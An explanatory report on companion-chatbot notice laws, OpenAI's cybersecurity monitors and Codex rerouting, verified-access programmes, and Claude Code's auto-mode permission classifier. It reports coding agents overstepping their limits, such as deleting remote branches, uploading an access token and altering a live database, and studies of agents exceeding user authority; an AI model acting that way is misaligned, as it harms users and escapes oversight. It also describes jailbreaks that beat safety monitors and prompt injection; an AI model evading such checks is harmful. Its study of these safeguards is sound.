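California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or work tasks, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

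The law has six main requirements:

- **Notice to anyone who might be misled.** If a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human, the operator must tell them clearly that they are not.
- **Extra duties towards known minors.** The operator must tell them that they are talking to AI. In a continuing conversation, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
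- **A suicide protocol.** An operator may not run the chatbot without a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it.
- **A suitability notice.** The operator must tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- **Annual reports.** From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols.
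- **A right to sue.** A person injured by a violation can seek a court order, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An adult who signs up for an app that advertises itself as an AI companion may never receive a notice, because a reasonable person wouldn't be misled. An earlier draft required a notice to every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

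The final version also gives operators a reason not to learn their users' ages. The extra duties begin only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, so a platform can avoid them by never asking.

The annual reports will be only a rough measure of safety. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the software has become more sensitive, and the count doesn't show how many people contacted the crisis service.

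### Adam's Law and the end of the three-hour rule

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors with a much longer list and leaves the rest of SB 243 in place.

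In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the deletion has no delayed date, so it should take effect with the law itself on 1 January 2027, but the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. Read literally, the text leaves six months in which California doesn't require a special AI notice for minors, though the general notice and the suicide protocol would still apply. Many operators will probably leave their reminders on, since switching them off for half a year would save little and look bad.

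From July, operators that admit children must notify them that they are dealing with AI and repeat the notice "periodically" during long conversations, though the law sets no interval. The law relies more on limits that work even if the child ignores the notice. By default, a child can spend at most one hour per session and two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations are also off by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults.

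Adam's Law also regulates what the chatbot itself tells a child. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, and from expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks. These rules address a weakness of "This is AI" notices, which do little good if the chatbot then implies otherwise, for example by writing "I missed you all day".

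### New York and the European Union

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since 5 November 2025. It requires operators to tell users of every age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Someone who chats from 8 pm to 1 am should see a notice at 8 and another by 11, but someone who opens the app ten times a day for 20 minutes might see only one that day. The law also requires operators to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service.

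Article 47 covers fewer products than SB 243 because it applies only to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. It excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general chatbot that some people treat as a friend may not be covered.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives customer service chatbots as an example. Companies don't have to give this notice if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and Article 50 sets no schedule for repeating it.

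Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus amendments had come into force six days earlier and delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. They left most of Article 50 unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes the one exception as a narrow one for labelling by older generative systems, so the duty to identify a chatbot applies now.

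| Law | Applies from | Who must receive a notice | Timing | Who can take an operator to task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone who would otherwise be misled, and all known minors | For minors, at least every three hours | Injured users |
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Every user of an AI companion | At the start, then at least every three hours | The attorney general |
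| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Anyone interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | National authorities |

New York has since added stricter rules for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed them on 28 October 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors. These include flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and the use of personal information shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The new rules cover almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Article 47 still applies. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

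### The case for reminders and the objection to them

Repeated reminders have two purposes. The first is to remind users that the companion is software, which a user may accept at 8 pm but give little thought to three hours into an emotional conversation. The second is to interrupt the session. New York's announcement of Article 47 listed the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. An interruption gives users a moment to notice the time and stop, which could help even those who haven't forgotten that the companion is software.

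Neither idea is evidence that a line of text every three hours changes what people do, though both are reasonable. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that compulsory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. Laestadius thinks it is a mistake to expect reminders to have much effect on people who knowingly choose to talk to a chatbot, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

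Their second argument is that a reminder can hurt the user. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they have nobody else may feel more alone when reminded that nobody is there. Campos-Castillo, quoted in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. Emphasizing that the companion exists somewhere else could be dangerous for a user with that wish.

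This case shows that a user can know a companion isn't human and still be desperately attached to it, but not that a reminder caused or worsened the danger. The argument about loneliness is plausible, but it is also plausible that a reminder would lead a lonely user to close the app and call a sister. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject reminders altogether. They expect less harm in less emotional conversations and want researchers to find out which wording and timing work best. They also want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

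The objection applies most strongly to a fixed schedule, which shows the notice at the same time to a user planning a fantasy adventure and to one who has just written that the companion is their only friend. New York's law requires a notice at least every three hours whatever the topic, so an operator can't delay it past that deadline for the second user. The operator could instead show reminders earlier and more often, at calm points in the conversation, so that the deadline rarely falls at a bad moment. The wording can help too. "You're talking to an AI. Is there someone you'd like to call tonight?" meets the same requirement as "This is not a person" and gives the user something to do next.

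### What experiments with AI labels have found

A notice could change what users know, how far they trust the chatbot, how much they rely on it and how they feel. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested the first two in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were randomly told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the message was.

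Labels seem to matter more for emotional support. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic AI-written reply, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated the replies labeled as human as more empathetic and supportive, and those replies produced more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

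If people find a reply less comforting when they remember that an AI wrote it, as this second result suggests, reminders might weaken a user's attachment over time, but they might also take some comfort away from a person who has no other source of it. Neither effect is certain on a companion app, because users have known from the beginning that an AI writes the replies, and a notice may not tell them anything they haven't already taken into account.

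Both experiments also measured immediate reactions to short texts, so they can't show whether a month of reminders leads a companion's users to spend less time on the app, see friends more often or become lonelier. Where the law allows, operators could test this by giving some adults a reminder to take a break, some a reminder that the companion is AI, and some both. The comparison would be useful because SB 243 combines the two messages for minors, and any effect may come entirely from the reminder to take a break.

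### Character.AI closes its chat to minors

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created, such as fictional heroes and imaginary boyfriends. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of such chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

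Barring minors from companion chat removes the problem of how to remind a child that a companion isn't human, but it depends on knowing who is a child. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation software with outside tools, including Persona, which OpenAI also uses. If the software wrongly classifies an adult as a minor, that person loses access to the companion or has to prove their age. Minors it fails to identify can keep chatting without the protections meant for children.

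Suppose an app has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are minors, and its software identifies 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would correctly flag 900,000 minors, miss 100,000 and wrongly flag 450,000 adults. Even with mediocre software, two-thirds of the flags in this invented example are correct, because minors are fairly common, unlike dangerous users. But many adults are still wrongly flagged, and those without a suitable document may find it hard to get back in.

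The new state laws will make age checks more common. Adam's Law requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, Eichen and Leong explain that operators will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store sends them. The bracket can be wrong when a teenager borrows a parent's phone. For websites, California's proposed rules would allow face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age. New York will require operators to offer more than one method, including at least one that works without government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. In most cases they must delete the information immediately after the check.

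The laws also give operators a reason to exclude minors. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 because it might have effectively banned children from using conversational bots, according to DLA Piper (2025). Adam's Law doesn't ban children's use, but an operator that excludes minors avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits, and has to do little more than check ages and publish how it does so. In New York, a product built around role play may have to exclude minors, because the new rules forbid a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is a human character, even a fictional one.

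Excluding teenagers can itself cause distress. A teenager who has confided in a character for a year loses it on a date the company chose, and this will probably be hardest for those who relied on it most. Character.AI's gradual reduction in hours may have made the loss easier for some users. Others may have moved to another chatbot with weaker protections, or lied about their age and stayed.

Adam's Law permits a less drastic option. An operator that doesn't want to check ages can apply the child protections to everyone, including the one-hour sessions and the two-hour daily limit, and lift them only for people it knows to be adults. A minor can't slip past the software, because nobody gets the adult version without proof. Adults who would rather not show their face or passport to a companion app would also have their sessions limited to an hour.

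## Cybersecurity requests through the OpenAI API and Codex

When people reach an OpenAI model through another company's product, OpenAI usually can't ask them anything, even their age, which a company running its own chatbot could ask. OpenAI can see which deployer's account sent a request and the text it contained, including any instructions the deployer's software added. It often doesn't know who typed the question, what was on the screen or how the person will use the answer.

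Many cybersecurity requests are dual-use, so the requester's purpose matters a great deal. OpenAI's example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who has copied the code.

OpenAI tightened its controls on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its internal risk rules. A model at that level could, for example, carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

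### How OpenAI checks a request

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests, such as educational exercises. For riskier requests that still have legitimate uses, such as large-scale scanning for weaknesses, the model gives a safe completion. It should refuse to help with harmful actions, such as stealing passwords from someone else's system.

A separate monitor checks both the user's prompts and the model's output. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges how dangerous that material is. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on cases that experts had labelled by hand:

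| Material checked | Dangerous cases caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the monitor's flags on prompts were wrong, as were about three-quarters of its flags on answers. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor, so the figures don't describe ordinary traffic. They do show that the monitor often misclassifies borderline requests, which security professionals are most likely to send. OpenAI accepted the extra false positives to catch more dangerous requests.

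Determined attackers can still get through. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks and found six that each worked on all six test requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a jailbreak in about ten hours that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. A monitor that fails after many attempts can still be useful if someone notices the attempts, so OpenAI also tracks each account's risk over time. On the API, however, one account may represent thousands of people.

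### Safety identifiers and the risk to a whole app

OpenAI addresses this problem with safety identifiers, which are codes for individual end users. The deployer hashes a user's email address or internal ID into a string that doesn't reveal the original, then attaches that string to all of the user's requests. For visitors who haven't logged in, it can send a code for the session instead, as OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* explains. The identifiers are optional. Some deployers reach several providers through an intermediary, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how one such service passes the codes on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

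OpenAI sets out the general sequence of API controls in its developer guide:

1. **Delay.** OpenAI may hold back an answer to a suspicious request while it runs further checks. If the request fails them, the user sees none of the answer.
2. **Warning.** If a deployer's traffic repeatedly reaches a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails the deployer. The deployer can also have warning and deactivation notices about a particular identifier sent to its own investigators or support staff.
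3. **Block on one user.** When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier.
4. **Block on the organisation.** If risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the deployer's whole organisation loses access to the model.

The identifier blocks described in that guide currently concern biology and chemistry, and OpenAI says it has no way to lift them. Its cybersecurity limits are temporary. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may suspend a single user, after human review and warnings, if the deployer sends identifiers; otherwise, all of the deployer's users may lose access. The deployer's software receives the error code "cyber_policy", and the deployer can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

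Some customers have an agreement under which OpenAI doesn't retain their data. For them, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, and the error can arrive partway through an answer.

An invented example shows how much the identifiers matter. A programming-help app has 10,000 users. One day, 9,999 of them send ten harmless requests each, and the other sends 200 requests for help breaking into a hospital's network. OpenAI's monitor flags all 200, along with 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 100.

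If the app sends user identifiers, OpenAI sees 200 flags on one identifier and about 100 spread across other users, most of whom have only one flag. It can suspend the abuser and leave the other 9,999 users alone. Without identifiers, OpenAI sees 300 flags from one business and can't tell whether they come from one person or 300, so it may suspend the entire app. If the suspension lasts seven days, the harmless users together lose almost 70,000 days of service.

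Without user identifiers, 100 harmless users who are each mistakenly flagged once look the same to OpenAI as one attacker flagged 100 times. Depending on its thresholds, OpenAI could therefore penalize a large app that has no attackers.

### How Codex switched users to a weaker model

In Codex, OpenAI deals with users directly, so it doesn't need a deployer's identifiers to tell them apart. In early 2026, when its monitor detected signs of suspicious activity, OpenAI rerouted the work from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills.

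Some users discovered the rerouting by accident. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, a paying customer said that Codex had become much slower and started to feel different one afternoon in February. The customer turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. Someone later complained in the thread that the problem was back, even though the customer had verified their identity.

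OpenAI started rerouting requests before most versions of Codex displayed a notice about it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said the notice was available in the latest test version of Codex's command-line tool and would reach the other versions within days. API logs also recorded which model had responded.

The monitor flagged some work that seems to have been unrelated to attacks. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints that users filed with OpenAI. One user was tidying up a user interface, another was competing in a machine-learning competition, and a third was reworking a video downloader that used the user's own browser cookies. These complaints are the users' own accounts and don't show how common such mistakes were. OpenAI expected its measures to affect a very small portion of traffic.

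OpenAI applied many of its checks to the whole account, so a mistaken flag could also downgrade the model used for unrelated work. Users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access, OpenAI's verification programme, so a web designer might have to show identification to get back a model they were already paying for. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. That would limit the damage from a mistaken flag to one answer, but it would also make it harder to notice someone who splits an attack into many innocent-looking requests.

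The system OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.6 later in the year combines the two approaches. According to an OpenAI help article, a user whose request needs an extra check now sees a message and can either wait for the result or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. Codex doesn't make this switch without telling the user. If the answer fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

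If many of an account's recent requests look risky, OpenAI may run these checks on everything the user sends, including questions about other subjects. OpenAI planned to apply this across Codex and ChatGPT, so a day of security work in one could slow down the other. Waiting is still a much smaller burden than unknowingly getting a weaker model, and the checks stop once the user's recent activity no longer looks risky. OpenAI hasn't abandoned rerouting altogether, since its current troubleshooting advice still lists a message telling users that their request has been sent to a fallback model.

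### Whether to tell the user

Anthropic defended Fable 5's hidden safeguard by saying that attackers can probe a visible one. That argument is weak for Codex, because the Hacker News customer discovered the switch by reading logs on their own computer, and a competent attacker could do the same. Ordinary users were more likely to miss the unannounced switch because they had no reason to check.

Those users could waste hours trying to find out why their instructions had stopped working, or accept worse code than they thought they were getting. Vaughan points out that companies with compliance duties also need to know which model did the work. A visible notice seems clearly better here, especially when the user can wait for the stronger model.

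It's harder to say how much the notice should explain. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the warning didn't identify the activity behind it. Naming the exact phrase that triggered a warning could help an attacker avoid it. But a date and a broad category, such as "password collection", would reveal little and let an honest developer find the relevant work. OpenAI should give more detail when it threatens to close an account than when it delays an answer, because the user has more to lose and more need to contest the decision.

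Users can also state their purpose in advance. Vaughan advises developers to write in their project instructions that the code has no offensive purpose, and to ask for weaknesses "so we can fix them before release". This may reduce false positives, but an attacker can write the same sentences, so OpenAI needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell developers from attackers.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

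OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Since August 2026 the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes an equivalent programme with three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, testing repairs | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a hardware security key |
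| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Identity or business registration, description of the work, account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Also evidence of security work, and background checks on staff |
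| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |

OpenAI says an individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with at least one physical security key. The key makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved account. OpenAI also relies on legal declarations and continued monitoring, because these checks don't prove that a verified person has permission to test a particular system.

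Approval for Daybreak Blue makes little difference to the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced tasks, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue removes filters around the model, but the model's training still causes it to refuse. The test doesn't measure everyday defensive work, where Daybreak Blue may help much more.

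Approved users still have to turn on the looser rules themselves, for instance by switching on Daybreak in the Codex app. Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on some of OpenAI's strongest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so a verified defender may have to choose between a more capable model and a more permissive one.

OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue while correcting a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to approve them.

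Both companies have stricter requirements for people who want to do offensive work. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their record. Small firms can qualify for Red Team Access, but they need evidence such as staff certifications and a recent test report. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

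The two companies also build their restricted products differently. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber further for security work. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names in November 2026, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is available to the public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for approved users, and Anthropic adjusts the model's cybersecurity safeguards to each user's tier.

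Releasing the same model twice gives ordinary customers its full ability in subjects the safeguards don't cover. It also means Anthropic relies heavily on those safeguards, because someone who gets past them on Fable 5.2 can use the same underlying skills that Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos 5.2.

### Why approval doesn't extend to customers

OpenAI tells organisations not to enable Daybreak for customer-facing products, probably because it has checked the organisation and its security staff but not its customers. If the programming-help app in the example turned on Daybreak Red for all its traffic, the user attacking a hospital would get help that OpenAI reserves for vetted professionals.

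A company that serves customers through the API can still use Daybreak internally. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI earlier advised companies to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work. OpenAI now lets them enable Daybreak only for selected API projects, which keeps customer traffic separate without a second organisation account. Firms that want to sell services based on these models need to join a partner programme, described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

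Anthropic has published more detailed conditions for companies that use Claude to serve customers. A security firm can apply to use Claude on a client's behalf if its staff operate the model and review the results before the client receives them. A company can also apply to offer a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can write their own prompts. These conditions make sense because an unvetted customer who can't direct the model has much less opportunity to misuse it.

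In August, Anthropic also made a restricted model, Mythos 5, available in its own Claude Security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Mythos 5 is the predecessor of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

### What the deployer has to do

OpenAI and Anthropic can check the text that reaches them and cut off accounts. The deployer has to handle most enforcement that depends on knowing the user or controlling the product.

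| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing abuse | Looks for patterns by account or identifier | Gives each user a stable identifier |
| Keeping blocked users out | Rejects requests with a blocked identifier | Stops the person from opening a new account |
| Explaining a block | Sends an error code or notice | Tells the user what happened and how to contest it |
| Limiting an agent's actions | Checks prompts and output for danger | Controls the agent's access to files and networks, and requires approval for risky steps |
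| Protecting people who receive advice | Sets conditions of use | Arranges expert review and tells customers about the AI |

Sending identifiers does little for a deployer that lets anyone open unlimited accounts, because an abuser can return with a new identifier. If OpenAI wrongly blocks a user over biology and can't lift the block, the deployer should raise the case with OpenAI before restoring access with a new identifier, because doing so would be the same kind of evasion the deployer is supposed to prevent.

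Anthropic's Usage Policy, as revised in September 2025, places further duties on deployers of consumer products in fields such as health and law, where bad advice could seriously harm someone. A qualified professional must review the advice before the customer receives it, and the deployer must tell the customer that AI helped to produce it.

Anthropic can't confirm from API traffic alone that a deployer does either of these things. A question about a drug dose may look the same whether a pharmacist or a patient will read the answer. The deployer knows who will read it and can build the product so that the answer goes to a pharmacist first.

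OpenAI advises deployers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each proposed action with what the customer has authorised, and to block the action if no review is available. For example, if the reviewer were offline, an agent testing one company's website would stop rather than follow a link into another company's system, even if stopping delayed the test.

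## Permission prompts in the coding assistant Claude Code

OpenAI's cybersecurity checks look for users who may be planning an attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can do serious damage even when the user means no harm, because it edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For example, it could delete the wrong folder before the user has read the command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes incidents inside the company. Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server. It uploaded an engineer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster, and it tried to alter a live database. Anthropic says the model was overeager, trying to help but doing more than the user wanted. A filter on what users type probably would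 not have prevented these incidents, since nobody had asked for anything harmful. An assistant can also mistake a shared system for a test copy, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page (an attack called prompt injection).

Checking the finished code isn't enough either, because a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

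### Ways to control what the agent does

Claude Code offers four main approaches.

| Approach | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Claude Code asks before most file edits, commands and network access | Constant interruptions |
| Sandbox | Commands run in a closed-off environment with limited access to files and networks | Each new capability needs setting up |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything runs without a prompt | Almost no protection |
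| Auto mode | A classifier reviews the riskier actions in the user's place | The classifier makes mistakes |

Users can combine some of these. A sandbox, for example, limits what a command can reach even if a person or a classifier wrongly approved it.

Before auto mode, people who tired of the prompts often switched them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. Manual mode therefore often gave much less protection in practice than its name suggests.

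### What auto mode checks

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a trial for its Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The product sorts each action in three steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** Claude can read and search files in the project without a check. The user's own rules also apply, except that auto mode suspends any approval so broad that it would let arbitrary code run.
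2. **Edits inside the project.** Claude can change most files in the project folder freely, because programmers normally use version control, which records changes and lets them go back.
3. **Everything else.** The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it runs a second check, with reasoning, before deciding. It receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. This prevents Claude's explanations from influencing the decision and keeps out instructions hidden in web pages, but it also excludes useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude picks a job number from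 a list, the classifier can't check whose job it is.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation lists what the classifier blocks by default, including running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data outside, deploying to live systems and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Claude may install software components that a project already lists and upload code to the shared repository it is working in.

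Users can adjust these limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads it would otherwise allow. In a very long session, though, Claude Code may condense the conversation and drop that message, so a written rule is safer. Approval has to be specific. "You can force-push" doesn't permit Claude to overwrite a branch's history, because the user hasn't said which branch.

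When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes. In a scripted run there may be nobody to ask, in which case the blocked action doesn't run.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published three error rates in March:

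| Test set | Size | Error measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

One false alarm in 250 actions is a small burden, since it usually requires only a retry. Anthropic accepted more misses to get that low rate. The quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions but missed only 6.6% of overeager ones.

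The 17% figure is the most relevant to well-meaning users and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample was not random, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, which leaves out damage that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier and compare designs, which may have made the measured miss rate too low. The test shows that the classifier misses some real dangers, but it doesn't show whether it misses one in ten or one in four, or how often such dangers arise in a day's work.

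In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all changes never reached the classifier, because Claude made them by editing files in the project. The classifier missed 70% of the excessive actions it did review. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they chose much more ambiguous tasks.

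Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on a newer version in November and reported the results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19 of 52 that didn't. In one type of task, the user asked Claude to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit. Across Claude Code and two rival products, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no human or automated reviewer could have applied those rules without asking.

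Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, and which part of the system, Claude could change. With the added sentence, there were two misses on the 24 actions, down from 16 in a repeat of the original test. False blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents redid the tasks from the start with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a busy programmer's would be.

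Using Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger classifier, as the reviewer helped less than it seemed to. Misses fell to one in 24, but only because Opus refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. These refusals also blocked many harmless actions.

Anthropic has also paid outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic's changes in response cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection on three Claude models, 720 times each, and never succeeded while auto mode was on. But only 0.09% of attempts worked on Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the perfect result is due more to the models' own resistance than to auto mode.

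### The study with 1,053 testers

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Approving it had no real effect.

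The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

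Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. Anthropic sees signs of it in normal use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a careful user would also approve about 97% of requests if that share were harmless. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently do read and object when the question is about what they want done.

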